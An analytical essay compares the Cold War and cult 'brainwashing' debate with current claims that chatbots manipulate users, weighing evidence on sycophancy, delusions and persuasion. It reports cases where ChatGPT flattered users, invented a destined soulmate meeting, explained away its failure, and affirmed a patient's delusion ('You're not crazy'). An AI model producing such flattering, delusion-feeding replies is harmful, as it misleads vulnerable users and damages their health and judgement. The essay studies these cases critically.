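# Lessons from the brainwashing debate for claims that AI systems manipulate users

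## What the brainwashing debate was about and what is now said of chatbots

Brainwashing is the popular name, dating from 1950, for the idea that techniques can replace a person's beliefs against their will. Americans first applied the word to Communist China. From the 1970s to the 1990s, psychologists, sociologists, families and courts, mainly in the United States, argued over whether it also applied to new religious movements, scholars' neutral term for recent minority religions that critics call cults. The debate was as much about free will as about religion, because people disagreed over whether a group that held nobody prisoner could still take away a recruit's power to choose.

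People now make similar charges against chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer messages in ordinary language. Users and their relatives describe people who came to believe impossible things over weeks of conversation. Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, explicitly applies the language of brainwashing to AI. In *Brainwashing?*, an interview with the Harvard Gazette, she counts AI companions among the digital environments where targeted emotional connection often has a coercive element.

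One large difference between the two cases is that a chatbot may influence users in ways nobody intended. A church's recruiters want the newcomer to come to dinner, then to the weekend workshop, then to join. A chatbot's maker may have wanted a pleasant and useful product without anyone at the company wanting a particular user to believe a particular thing.

### How a Cold War word came to describe churches

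Edward Hunter, an American journalist who had worked in wartime intelligence and later with the CIA, brought the word "brainwashing" into public use in September 1950, in a Miami News article about how the Chinese Communist Party gained members. According to Pick's *The history of brainwashing*, Hunter adapted a common Chinese phrase, xǐ nǎo, meaning to wash the brain. Time magazine reported that a Chinese friend had used it in conversation. The Chinese phrase referred to correcting someone's social and political attitudes. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing*, American writers reinterpreted it as a process of mind control that the average person is helpless to resist.

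Hunter never specified how brainwashing worked. Pick, a historian and psychoanalyst, quotes him calling it "more akin to witchcraft with its incantations, trances, poisons and potions", and notes that his writings did not make clear how it differed from education or ordinary persuasion. Later users of the word had the same problem.

The Korean War seemed to prove that brainwashing was real. American prisoners confessed to germ warfare and made statements for their captors, and 21 refused to go home. Those 21 were a small share of the nearly 4,500 Americans still in captivity at the end, and 11 of them later asked to return, according to the encyclopedia entry *Brainwashing (Debate)*, which is sceptical of the theory. About ninety thousand North Korean and Chinese prisoners also refused to go home. Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein, who studied people coming out of Chinese captivity, found a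 good deal of collaboration under duress but very little lasting conversion. Their findings did not change the popular view. *The Manchurian Candidate*, a novel of 1959 and a film of 1962, made brainwashing a household word, according to *Brainwashing* by Introvigne, who belongs to CESNUR, a research centre that opposes the theory.

In the 1970s, people began applying the word "brainwashing" to religion. After the United States dropped its exclusion of Asian immigrants in 1965, Asian-led movements arrived and grew alongside home-grown ones. The best known were the Unification Church (whose members outsiders called Moonies), the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God. Their first American converts were mostly white, middle-class and well educated. According to Melton, in *Brainwashing and the Cults*, also published by CESNUR, full-time commitment upset parents most. A student would leave college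 and join a commune or a missionary team.

*Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars* (Langone, 2005) gives the other side's account of the same years, through the recollections of Henrietta Crampton, who founded one of the early parents' organisations. Crampton said that parents could at first visit a group's headquarters and talk to their children, and that many of the children then left. The groups responded by restricting contact and monitoring the conversations they still allowed. These conversations now sounded stilted and rehearsed to parents, and reminded them of Korea. According to Melton, the idea of brainwashing "came as a godsend" to such families because it looked like a scientific explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since parents may have noticed something real in those conversations but explained it with the wrong theory.

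Two events with little connection to the Moonies then spread the idea. In 1976 lawyers for Patty Hearst, a kidnapped heiress who had joined her captors in a bank robbery, argued that the captors had brainwashed her, but the jury convicted her. In November 1978 about 900 members of the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown in Guyana, some by suicide and others by murder, and people came to use "cult" to mean a deadly group.

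### The two camps and what each feared

In *The Two "Camps" of Cultic Studies*, Langone calls the two sides critics and sympathisers. They used harsher terms for each other, "anti-cultists" and "cult apologists". Langone was a critic, and ran the American Family Foundation, the research and education body on that side. The critics were parents, former members, and professionals, mostly in mental health. They had met people harmed by a group and wanted to prevent more harm. The sympathisers were mostly sociologists and scholars of religion. They had spent time with the movements and seen conversions much like those elsewhere, and they feared that the state and angry relatives would use the idea of "brainwashing" to justify overriding an adult's faith.

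That fear had grounds, because some parents hired deprogrammers, who seized members and held them until they gave up the group. Other parents asked judges for legal custody of their grown children, and former members sued the movements for damages. Courts therefore had to decide whether an adult's religious decision was really their own, and a judge who answers that question comes close to judging the religion. Families were worried about a son or daughter. Scholars were defending a principle, but they also had their professional standing at stake, since both camps supplied expert witnesses and some movements sponsored academic work.

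The dispute distorted what each side published. The sociologist Eileen Barker, a leading sympathiser, admitted in a 1995 address that "social scientists have withheld information about the movements" for fear that opponents would use it to justify deprogramming. Langone, who quotes the address, thinks the same criticism applies, with minor changes, to the movements' critics. He concedes that his own organisation moved towards simpler stories than its research supported because it needed to reach the media.

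### What people now say of chatbots

The present complaints fall roughly into four kinds. The gravest is that chatbots feed delusions. Micky Small, a Californian screenwriter, was using ChatGPT to work on scripts in the spring of 2025 when, by her account, it began producing messages in which it had been with her "through lifetimes". Later messages promised that she would meet a soulmate on a named beach at sunset on April 27. She went, and nobody came. *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) draws partly on transcripts that Small shared. The press often calls such cases "AI psychosis". "Chatbot-associated delusions" is a more careful term for false fixed beliefs that develop or worsen during heavy use, because it leaves the cause open. Clinicians take these cases seriously but don't think they are common. *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (American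 Psychological Association, 2026) describes psychologists pressing for safeguards, while *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that at one large medical centre, 61 per cent of the cases involved patients in a first episode of psychosis.

A second complaint is that chatbots flatter people into bad decisions. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes Chad Nicholls, who spent money for six months with flattering encouragement from ChatGPT. Nicholls said he had not turned to it for role play or companionship.

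Chatbots are also accused of keeping people in conversation. Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT. When the soulmate failed to appear, ChatGPT first generated an apology in its ordinary style, then returned to its earlier persona and gave her new reasons for hope. She continued for another month, until a second appointment, at a Los Angeles bookstore at 3:14 p.m., also came to nothing. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports the broader accusation that companies design commercial chatbots to keep users on the platform. The journalist Miles Klee acknowledges in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions* that the companies deny this, but plainly does not believe them.

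The last complaint concerns politics. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates, and on average the participants moved towards that candidate. This example differs from the others because people directed the influence, as the researchers had told the chatbot which candidate to argue for.

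People who recognise themselves in such stories have begun to organise. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his twenties, started the Human Line Project in April 2025 after watching a relative go through a delusion, and has since heard from more than 400 people with similar accounts, according to CBS News. The resemblance to the parents' organisations of the 1970s seems strong, though it is an inference.

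### Why training on approval can produce flattery

A company builds a chatbot in two broad stages. It first trains a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting program can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably give helpful answers. In the second stage, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The company typically uses these judgements to train another program to estimate how much a person would like a reply. It then adjusts the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies get higher estimates. The company can also use ratings from ordinary users in this stage.

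Approval here stands in for quality, which often works because people prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. It works less well when they can't recognise them or would rather not. Suppose someone submits a weak business plan. One reply points out the flaw that will sink it, and another calls the plan bold and offers to draft the pitch. If raters choose the second even slightly more often, the adjustments favour praise, and this tendency can carry over to other plans and other users. No engineer has to write an instruction to flatter. The result is called sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, explains in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

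Companies can train against this tendency, for example by teaching raters to mark down flattery. OpenAI told Bond that it had trained a later model to detect signs of delusion and calm such conversations. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o, the model Small had used, which it had criticised as too sycophantic.

Sycophancy may not explain everything in Small's case either. She insists that she never asked for role play or past lives. The transcript passages that Bond quotes concern the two failed meetings, so her recollection is the only evidence of how it began. She had long been interested in New Age ideas, and her earlier messages may have suggested the theme without her asking for it. She later said the chatbot was reflecting what she wanted to hear and also "expanding upon" it. Training on approval explains the reflecting fairly well, but the expanding needs a further explanation,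 perhaps the model's general ability to continue a story once one has started.

### Four claims inside one accusation

Anyone who says that a chatbot manipulated a user, or that a church brainwashed a recruit, is claiming that influence occurred, that it was illegitimate, that it caused harm, and that someone is accountable for it. Any of these four claims can be true while another is false, and evidence for one may be nearly useless for another.

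Saying that a chatbot influenced someone is a causal claim, so it requires some idea of what the person would have believed or done otherwise. Random assignment is valuable because it provides this, while a transcript alone usually does not. ChatGPT's influence on Small's trip is about as clear as influence gets, because she would not have waited by a particular lifeguard stand on April 27 without getting the place and date from somewhere. Its influence on her belief in soulmates and past lives is much less clear, because she already believed in past lives.

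Judging whether influence was illegitimate takes a standard as well as facts, since teachers and friends change people's minds constantly. On most accounts, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, though accounts differ on whether it must be hidden or intended. False statements count towards a finding of manipulation. Small repeatedly asked whether what she was reading was real, and by her account none of the replies retracted it. The election experiments, by contrast, prove that influence occurred but leave open whether it was legitimate, since a voter who changes sides after hearing accurate arguments has no obvious complaint.

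Showing harm requires evidence about people's health, money, work and relationships. A convert may be happier in a movement that her parents detest, and honest advice can ruin the person who takes it. Who is answerable depends on duties, knowledge and control. A recruiter who lied about who was issuing the invitation was clearly answerable. For a chatbot, the question is unsettled, and people are already suing OpenAI over it. CBS News reports that the company has described sycophancy as unintended, which is relevant to what it wanted but does not settle what it knew or what it should have done once it knew.

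The older debate often ran these claims together, and the word "brainwashing" made this easy to do. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, published in a journal of the critics' camp, find that scholars never settled whether the word named a condition in a person's mind or a programme that an organisation runs. Someone who had shown that a programme was intense and deceptive could thus seem to have shown that it worked. Barker tried to separate the two, arguing that a deceived recruit can still decide, and might have decided differently with better information. Langone thought most of his colleagues would agree with her.

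Lawsuits encouraged stronger claims. The psychologist Margaret Singer, the critics' most prominent expert witness, wrote in 1979 of group practices that amount to conditioning "intentionally or not", a fairly modest claim about influence that left motive aside. Melton maintains that in court she went further and testified that the groups had overpowered their members' free will, because the large damages that plaintiffs sought depended on that claim. This is an opponent's reading of her testimony, but the incentive was real. Introvigne also accuses the critics of circular reasoning, saying they "knew" that a group used brainwashing because nobody would otherwise hold such strange beliefs. It would be just as circular to treat the oddity of a chatbot user's ideas as proof that the chatbot put them there.

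The sympathisers also drew too much from their evidence. They showed that the movements recruited few of the people they approached and soon lost many of those recruits. This is strong evidence against an irresistible technique but weak evidence about whether particular members were harmed, and Langone complained that scholars dismissed former members' reports as "atrocity tales". A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it answered Small by pointing to its hundreds of millions of other users.

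## The theory of coercive persuasion and how it was extended

Edgar Schein, an American psychologist, supplied the mechanism that Hunter had left out, and used the term "coercive persuasion" because he thought "brainwashing" misled people. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) described prisoners who had met intense and prolonged persuasion in a situation they could not escape. Their captors had "coerced [them] into allowing themselves to be persuaded". Force kept the prisoners from leaving, but any change of mind came from argument, pressure by companions and their own efforts to make sense of what was happening. The researchers found no sign that Chinese or Soviet interrogators had drawn on Pavlov's conditioning experiments, as popular writers supposed.

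Schein had concluded from interviews with American soldiers released from Korea in 1953 that the Chinese were much better at controlling prisoners' social life than at changing their minds. He then turned to American civilians whom the Communists had imprisoned in China. Some arrived in Hong Kong insisting that they had been spies and that their jailers had been lenient, though there was no evidence of spying and the treatment had been brutal. Schein's team interviewed 15 people, choosing those who had been subjected to the programme at its most intense, whether or not they had yielded. Such a sample can suggest how the process works but not how often it succeeds, and the team asked readers to treat its conclusions as hypotheses.

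### Schein's three stages

Schein adapted his model from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In this model, a belief is stable because many forces hold it in balance, including a person's self-image, the opinions of people who matter to them, and a dislike of uncertainty. To change the belief, someone must upset the balance (unfreezing), offer a direction (changing), and then help the new belief settle (refreezing).

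Unfreezing in a Chinese prison meant removing everyone who could confirm the prisoner's idea of who he was. The authorities withheld his mail or gave him only the unfavourable letters. Guards called him by a number instead of his name. If he took up too much room in his sleep, his cellmates might treat it as a sign of a bad political attitude. Cold, hunger and lack of sleep also wore him down, but Schein and colleagues thought them less important than one might suppose.

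By then the prisoner wanted a way out but did not know what would satisfy his captors, who usually rejected invented confessions. In the changing stage he found a model, most often a cellmate who was further along in his own reform and perhaps had the same occupation. He began to treat this man's judgements as information about himself, and so learned to see his past from what the Communists called "the people's standpoint". He understood only then what he was supposed to confess. The only consistent mark of the influenced prisoners was a fierce struggle with more reformed cellmates, followed by identification with one or more of them.

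Refreezing came from the cellmates' approval and from long study sessions that supplied reasons for the new outlook. Prisoners lost this support when they were released. Almost all of them had confessed to something, but very few came home with lasting changes in attitude. Even these few had not switched their basic loyalty to the Communists, though they had moved somewhat to the left, cared more about the poor and thought less of money and ambition.

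Schein's model would be weakened if prisoners who kept their outside ties had changed as often as those who lost them, or if new beliefs had lasted just as well when no one around the prisoner shared them. Fifteen hand-picked cases were not enough to settle either point.

### Lifton's eight features

Robert Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Most of the Westerners had just been released from prison, and the Chinese intellectuals had gone through the official "thought reform" programme at universities or special revolutionary colleges. Schein described the stages a person went through, whereas Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, described the person's surroundings. He listed eight features of those surroundings and offered them as criteria for judging any group.

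Most of the examples below concern a French physician whom Lifton calls Dr Charles Vincent. He had practised in China for twenty years before the authorities arrested him and held him for three and a half years.

| Feature | What it means | Example from the prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Control over what a person hears and says | Cellmates wrote down Vincent's words, movements and expressions for the prison officials |
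| Mystical manipulation | Engineered events and feelings that seem spontaneous and serve a higher purpose | Campaigns over hygiene or confession took on the air of a moral crusade |
| Demand for purity | A division of all thoughts into good and evil, which makes guilt constant | Vincent had to search his past for "imperialist" influences and denounce them |
| Cult of confession | Endless disclosure, including of invented sins | Vincent made up a spy ring, then tried to recall every conversation of twenty years |
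| Sacred science | A doctrine that is both holy and scientifically certain | When Vincent asked why China had not seized all capitalist property, cellmates had to explain until he was convinced |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases that bring thinking to an end | "The people's standpoint" made no distinction between news and intelligence, so mentioning the price of shoes became espionage |
| Doctrine over person | Rewriting experience to fit the theory | Cellmates recast Vincent's medical practice as a cloak for spying |
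| Dispensing of existence | Deciding who has a right to exist | Some political criminals faced execution in two years unless they showed progress in reform |

Vincent's captors kept him awake for eight days and nights, much of that time in chains. After about two months they suddenly removed the chains, let him sleep and spoke kindly to him, and he worked harder at his confession than before. He then had study sessions for ten to sixteen hours a day. He agreed only in words at first, but over weeks and months he began to apply the group's judgements to himself. After his release, he told Lifton that re-education, seen from the people's side, is "to die and be born again".

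The programme could get a confession from nearly anyone, but it seldom produced a lasting believer, even after years of captivity. Lifton followed up many of the Westerners three or four years later and counted one true convert among the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. He had heard of only one or two more among scores of others. Most of his subjects had become more hostile to Communism than they were before their arrest. Many still carried fear and guilt from the programme, and some felt that surviving it had strengthened them.

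### Taking the prison away

Margaret Singer and the social psychologist Richard Ofshe argued that a group could achieve comparable control without physically confining its members. In the mid-1980s Singer chaired a task force of the American Psychological Association, whose draft report CESNUR later published as part of its case against the theory. In that draft, *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues attributed sometimes radical changes in belief to "systematic manipulations of social and psychological influence techniques". Their examples, none of which mentioned locks or guards, included isolation from family and friends, group pressure, control of information, and encouraging dependence on the group and fear of leaving it.

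Put as an argument, the thesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Chinese programmes changed what people believed and did.
2. Social techniques, and not captivity itself, produced the change.
3. Some new religious movements use the same techniques, or stronger ones, on people who are free to go.
4. Therefore these movements can override their members' will without holding them captive.

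The first premise is true of behaviour but mostly false of lasting belief. The second has some support. The encyclopedia entry *Extreme Influence* lists four mechanisms common to the programmes that researchers first studied: an attack on the person's sense of self, reliance on peers, new bonds with the controllers, and control of communication. Schein had also played down physical hardship. But the social pressure in a cell was hard to resist partly because the prisoner could not leave. The prison studies cannot show whether captivity mattered, because they do not compare captives with free people under the same pressure.

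Ofshe and Singer defended the third premise in a 1986 paper, *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*. They thought that newer groups attacked more central parts of a person than the political opinions the Chinese had targeted. They also argued that a shared world view, monitoring by peers and sanctions could together turn someone into a "highly deployable agent" of an organisation. This plausibly explains why committed members obeyed, but it doesn't show that they had no choice about becoming committed.

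The conclusion is much stronger than the premises. In *United States v. Fishman*, one of the rulings that rejected the theory as expert evidence, the federal judge Jensen (1990) recorded Singer and Ofshe's contention that they could pinpoint how much non-physical coercion would overcome the will of a person with a given personality. Jensen responded that most people hand over their money to a mugger with a knife, while only some give to a harmless beggar. An observer can't see free will, but can see how far a situation narrows what people do. By that measure, the movements look more like the beggar, since they recruited few of the people they approached.

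Schein's book can be read either way on whether coercive persuasion requires captivity. His subjects were prisoners who could not escape, and everything he learned about the strength of the process came from them. Yet near the end of the book, Schein and colleagues apply the model to anyone kept from leaving by "physical, social, or psychological forces". Their examples include a novice who wants to quit a religious order after half a year but finds that everyone regards leaving as moral weakness, a customer who finds it awkward to cut off a salesman, and a churchgoer who stays through a sermon that makes him miserable. Jensen excluded the testimony but accepted this wider reading, and he rejected the government's claim that Schein and Lifton thought extreme force essential.

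Lifton's work also partly supports each side. The Chinese intellectuals he studied were not in prison, and he counted the threat of ostracism as coercion. But he held that some coercion was part of every form of thought reform. He also compared thought reform with a university department whose head tolerates only one doctrine, and concluded that the department differed because its students could still choose another life outside it.

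Singer and Ofshe therefore had good grounds for saying that Schein's definition applied beyond prisons, but they could not use it to show that the process was powerful. Schein had deliberately kept the concept morally neutral so that it could cover influence he approved of. If a convent, Alcoholics Anonymous and a sales pitch can all involve coercive persuasion, then finding it in a religious movement does not show that members lost the ability to choose.

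An open group might, though, sustain new beliefs better than a prison. Prisoners lost the company that supported those beliefs as soon as they went home, whereas a convert who moves into a commune keeps it. Schein mentions an informal survey after a Billy Graham crusade in New York, which found that only the converts who joined local churches kept their faith. He also noticed that seeing a single act of brutality could almost inoculate a person against the Communists, and people at a friendly weekend workshop get no such warning. These are reasonable grounds for expecting belief to last longer, but they apply to any welcoming congregation, and people who accept an invitation differ from people under arrest.

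Researchers can test Singer and Ofshe's thesis. If the techniques overpower people, most of those who attend the same workshop should end up committed, whatever they were like when they arrived. It would be strong evidence against the thesis if most guests went home and the few who stayed were already looking for something of the kind.

### Zablocki's version: the cost of leaving

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist who had studied communes, proposed a more modest theory in the late 1990s. He argued that brainwashing happens to people who are already inside a group and makes leaving feel unbearable. He did not use it to explain why people join. Recruits may come for ordinary reasons, and scholars who regard converts as active seekers can agree with him on that point.

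A group that demands a great deal tends to lose members, and it can't watch everyone who remains. Its leaders gain if members come to feel that they could not be themselves anywhere else. In Zablocki's theory, a member under stress and isolation gives up an earlier identity for one that depends on the group's approval. Leaving then means losing that new identity as well as friends and a home. Zablocki too spoke of deployable agents, people who keep obeying when nobody is there to make them. His theory can explain why an unhappy member stays despite knowing that they are free to leave.

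Dick Anthony, a psychologist who advised lawyers defending the movements, thought that Zablocki had preserved a bad idea by making it vague. He argued that terms such as Zablocki's were too imprecise to test and still relied on Hunter's picture of a helpless victim. He also argued that Schein and Lifton had found little involuntary conversion, and that the people most affected were already inclined to respond. The prison studies partly support the second point. Schein thought that prisoners who were prone to social guilt or lacked firm commitments were easier to influence, and Lifton believed that people differed in their attraction to all-or-nothing beliefs.

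Anthony's point about predisposition is a stronger objection to Singer and Ofshe than to Zablocki, because someone may join a group because it suits them and still find, five years later, that the group has made it very hard to leave. The complaint about vagueness is more serious for Zablocki, since his theory can explain any case if staying is taken as proof that leaving was too hard. Testing the theory requires a measure of that difficulty that does not depend on whether the person left.

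Researchers could use such a measure to compare former members with people who have left a monastery, an army or a long marriage. If the loss of friends, housing and income accounted for all of the former members' distress, brainwashing would not be needed to explain it. The theory would also be less plausible if unhappy members generally left as soon as someone offered them a bed and a job.

### Hassan's checklist

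People were using Lifton's list in practice long before anyone had tested it. In the preface to the 1989 edition, Lifton recalls hearing that deprogrammers were using his chapter on the eight features, and then that leaders of the groups were studying it too, supposedly to show that it did not describe them. Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church and now a leading advocate of the theory, went through deprogramming in 1976. He says in his introduction to an extract by Lifton, *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform (Brainwashing, Mind Control)*, that Lifton's 1961 book was instrumental in his deprogramming.

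Hassan later made his own checklist, the BITE model, named for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Its items include regulating members' sleep and diet, discouraging outside sources of information, teaching members to block critical thoughts, and making them afraid to leave. In his 2020 doctoral dissertation, he used a survey to examine whether the checklist could serve as a measuring instrument. A survey of former members who already think of their group as a cult can show that the items tend to occur together in their memories. To show that the checklist picks out harmful groups, a survey would also need to include contented members and people from demanding groups that nobody calls cults.

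Critics object that many of the items fit ordinary institutions. Armies regulate sleep and dress, convents limit outside contact, and many families use guilt. Hassan replies that influence runs along a continuum from healthy to destructive, so no single item decides the matter. That is sensible, but the checklist still has no clear point at which influence becomes control. Lifton had warned that relatively moderate environments often show some of the features he listed, and that quick comparisons can mislead.

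A fair test of the checklist would have raters score many groups without knowing their reputations, and then compare the scores with what later happened to the members. If armies and convents scored as high as groups with a record of abuse, or if high scores did not predict harm, the checklist would have failed to distinguish harmful groups from others.

### Lemov's hyper-persuasion

Rebecca Lemov applies the idea furthest from its original setting, the prison. In *The Instability of Truth* (2025) she uses the term "hyper-persuasion" for influence closely tailored to the individual, as on social media platforms that collect data about what their users feel and do. She sees companion bots, chatbots that offer friendship or romance, as part of the same development. She focuses more on emotion than on argument, because in her account people become open to a new belief when something touches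 a hurt or a longing. A system that records their responses may find these hurts and longings without anyone looking for them.

Lemov, a historian, connects the techniques of the prison camps to those of the smartphone. Such a history can show that the later techniques resemble the earlier ones, but not that they are equally strong. Experimenters can at least test the claim of hyper-persuasion by comparing messages tailored to a person's own data with messages that are the same for everyone. If the tailored messages were no more persuasive, the term "hyper" would be unjustified.

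### Which of Lifton's features could a chatbot meet?

Schein and Lifton wrote about people controlling other people, so applying their ideas to a chatbot is an inference. Some of the features Lifton described apply fairly easily.

*Loading the language* is one of Lifton's criteria for thought reform. Over weeks of conversation, a user and a chatbot can build up a private vocabulary, which the chatbot will repeat as often as the user does. But Lifton meant words that stop thought, and most chatbots will readily put the same idea in other words when asked.

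When Micky Small's soulmate failed to appear, ChatGPT supplied new reasons for hope. This also resembles what Lifton calls *doctrine over person*, the habit of protecting a story by explaining away whatever contradicts it.

*Sacred science* partly fits. A chatbot can present a user's theory as both a revelation and a proof, with equations if the user wants them. But it has no fixed creed, and may present the opposite theory to the next user.

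*Mystical manipulation* fits Small's case less well. A destined meeting at a named place and time resembles it, but Lifton was describing events that someone had planned to seem spontaneous, and in Small's case there may have been no planner.

The features that depend on guilt and punishment fit chatbots badly. Users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, but this is very different from the *cult of confession*, in which prisoners who stayed silent were criticized and could be put back in chains. The *demand for purity* is almost the reverse of sycophancy, since a flattering chatbot tells people that they are fine as they are. A chatbot might encourage a user to think that unbelievers don't matter, as in the *dispensing of existence*, but it has no power to expel or execute anyone.

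The remaining element is *milieu control*, on which Lifton thought everything else depended. A chatbot controls only its own replies. The user can close the laptop, ring a sister or ask a different chatbot, and no cellmate is writing down what she says. The nearest equivalent is the time she spends talking to the chatbot. Days as long as the ones Small spent with ChatGPT leave little room for other people, even though nobody forbids contact with them.

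Schein's work suggests that a chatbot might not need to control the user's surroundings so completely. He and his colleagues hypothesized that a new belief needs confirmation from only one person who matters to the believer. If a chatbot can fill that role, it could help to refreeze a belief while the user still lives among sceptics. If it can't, delusions should depend mainly on isolation, and they should be rare among heavy users who still talk every day with people who disagree with them.

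## Accounts from people who left, and case reports of chatbot users

The case against the new religious movements rested mainly on what former members told psychologists. Margaret Singer stated in a 1983 court declaration that she had interviewed 260 people who had left the Unification Church. She concluded that its recruiters had taken away members' capacity to choose and that membership had harmed them psychologically.

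In February 1987 the American Psychological Association and 23 scholars criticised this evidence in a brief to the California Supreme Court. The brief supported the Church, which two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, were suing. Many of the scholars belonged to the sympathisers' camp, and the Association withdrew its signature six weeks later, for what it called procedural reasons. The brief's criticisms of Singer's method still deserve an answer.

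One complaint was that Singer had no written record of most of the interviews and had published no statistical breakdown of them in a scientific journal. Other researchers therefore couldn't see what she had asked, how many people had described each symptom, or how many had told her something that did not fit her conclusions.

The other complaint was about the people she had interviewed. In a 1979 article for Psychology Today, Singer wrote that at least 75 per cent of her interviewees had not left their groups voluntarily, and that most had seen deprogrammers.

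### How people left and what they said afterwards

Several researchers studied former members and considered how they had left. Solomon (1981) surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church, and Galanter (1983) studied 66. Wright (1984) studied people who had left controversial groups voluntarily. Lewis (1986) surveyed 154 former members of various groups, 42 of them from the Unification Church.

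According to the brief by the American Psychological Association and its co-signers, these studies showed that deprogrammed people were far more hostile to their old group than voluntary leavers, and far more likely to say that it had brainwashed them. Most deprogrammed people gave that explanation, but almost none of Wright's voluntary leavers did. Lewis and Bromley (1987) also found that emotional distress was much more common among the deprogrammed. Lewis and Bromley signed the brief, so they were partly citing themselves, but Solomon, Galanter and Wright did not sign it.

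The simplest explanation is that deprogrammers taught people the theory. Lewis considered presenting it one of the most essential parts of a deprogramming, and Singer herself testified in a British case that deprogrammers told members how mind control had been brought about. Deprogrammed people who were asked how they came to join might therefore have repeated what their deprogrammers had told them.

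The brainwashing theory was also useful to the whole family. A daughter could come home without having to defend the two years she had spent in the group, and her parents could regard the abduction they had paid for as a rescue. People who left on their own had less need of the theory, because they had already shown that they could walk out and probably found it harder to believe that they had been powerless.

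The brief does not discuss another possible explanation, which is that parents did not choose whom to abduct at random. They presumably worried most about children who had cut off contact or seemed most changed, and a member who was about to leave anyway did not need a deprogrammer. Members who were deprogrammed may therefore already have been under stronger influence and in more distress. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of deprogramming from the reasons that led parents to arrange it, but they do show that people who were forced to leave are not representative of everyone who left.

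### How a sample of leavers can mislead

An example shows how large the error can be. The brief quotes an estimate, from a former member who had also worked as a deprogrammer, that the United States had about 20,000 former Unification Church members, of whom only several hundred had been removed by force. Suppose that 400 were removed by force and, purely for illustration, that 80 per cent of them say they were brainwashed, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Suppose also that a psychologist interviews 260 former members, three quarters of whom were removed by force.

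| How they left | All leavers | Of these, say "brainwashed" | Interviewed | Of these, say "brainwashed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By force | 400 | 320 | 195 | 156 |
| By their own choice | 19,600 | 392 | 65 | 1 |
| Total | 20,000 | 712 (3.6%) | 260 | 157 (60%) |

The psychologist hears about brainwashing in 60 per cent of her interviews, although fewer than 4 per cent of all leavers would mention it. This is selection bias: the people studied differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Interviewing more people would not help if she found them in the same way. If she had noted how each person left, she could correct the figure by weighting each group by its true size. This is one reason Singer's missing records matter.

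The example concerns only what leavers say. A critic of the movements could reply that the groups had brainwashed everyone and that only the deprogrammed had realised it. Counting leavers' opinions can't refute that claim. Researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on how leavers, deprogrammed or not, interpret the past, such as how many workshop guests went on to join.

### Four other explanations for the harm

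Singer's interviewees may well have been suffering. The American Psychological Association and its co-signers argued that she had not shown the Church to be the cause, and listed four other explanations that she had failed to rule out:

1. The condition came first. An anxious or depressed person may have joined in the hope of relief.
2. A third factor caused both. Someone from an unhappy family may be more likely to join a commune and more likely to be distressed.
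3. The intervention caused it. Abduction and days of confinement could disturb anyone.
4. Readjustment caused it. People who leave an absorbing way of life often feel lost and indecisive for a while, whatever that life was like.

Singer knew this kind of reasoning well. In 1966 she criticised studies that claimed patients' emotional traits caused their allergies, or the reverse. She said the traits might have come first, a third factor might explain both, or being ill might produce the traits. She also noted that many of the allergic patients were already in psychiatric treatment, so the researchers might have been comparing neurotic people with everyone else.

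A list of alternatives does not show that any of them is true. The signatories also claimed that a significant body of evidence showed that membership tended to relieve distress. One of the studies they cited was a clinical study of four members. Current members also have their own reasons to describe a group favourably, as the signatories acknowledged in a footnote. To decide among the explanations, someone would have had to examine recruits before they joined and follow them for years, alongside similar people who attended a workshop but did not join.

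### Ms A and her brother

Doctors have begun to publish cases of chatbot-associated delusions, and the best documented can be compared with the four explanations in some detail. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had never had mania or psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. She had worked with language models and understood how they functioned, but had not used chatbots.

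After 36 hours without sleep while on call, Ms A began using ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. She asked it some mundane questions, but she also wanted to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another night awake with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

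ChatGPT first warned her that it could not replace her brother and that nobody could download his full consciousness. It then listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A few hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, spoke rapidly, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

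Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She also went back to using ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, a newer model that she had found "much harder to manipulate".

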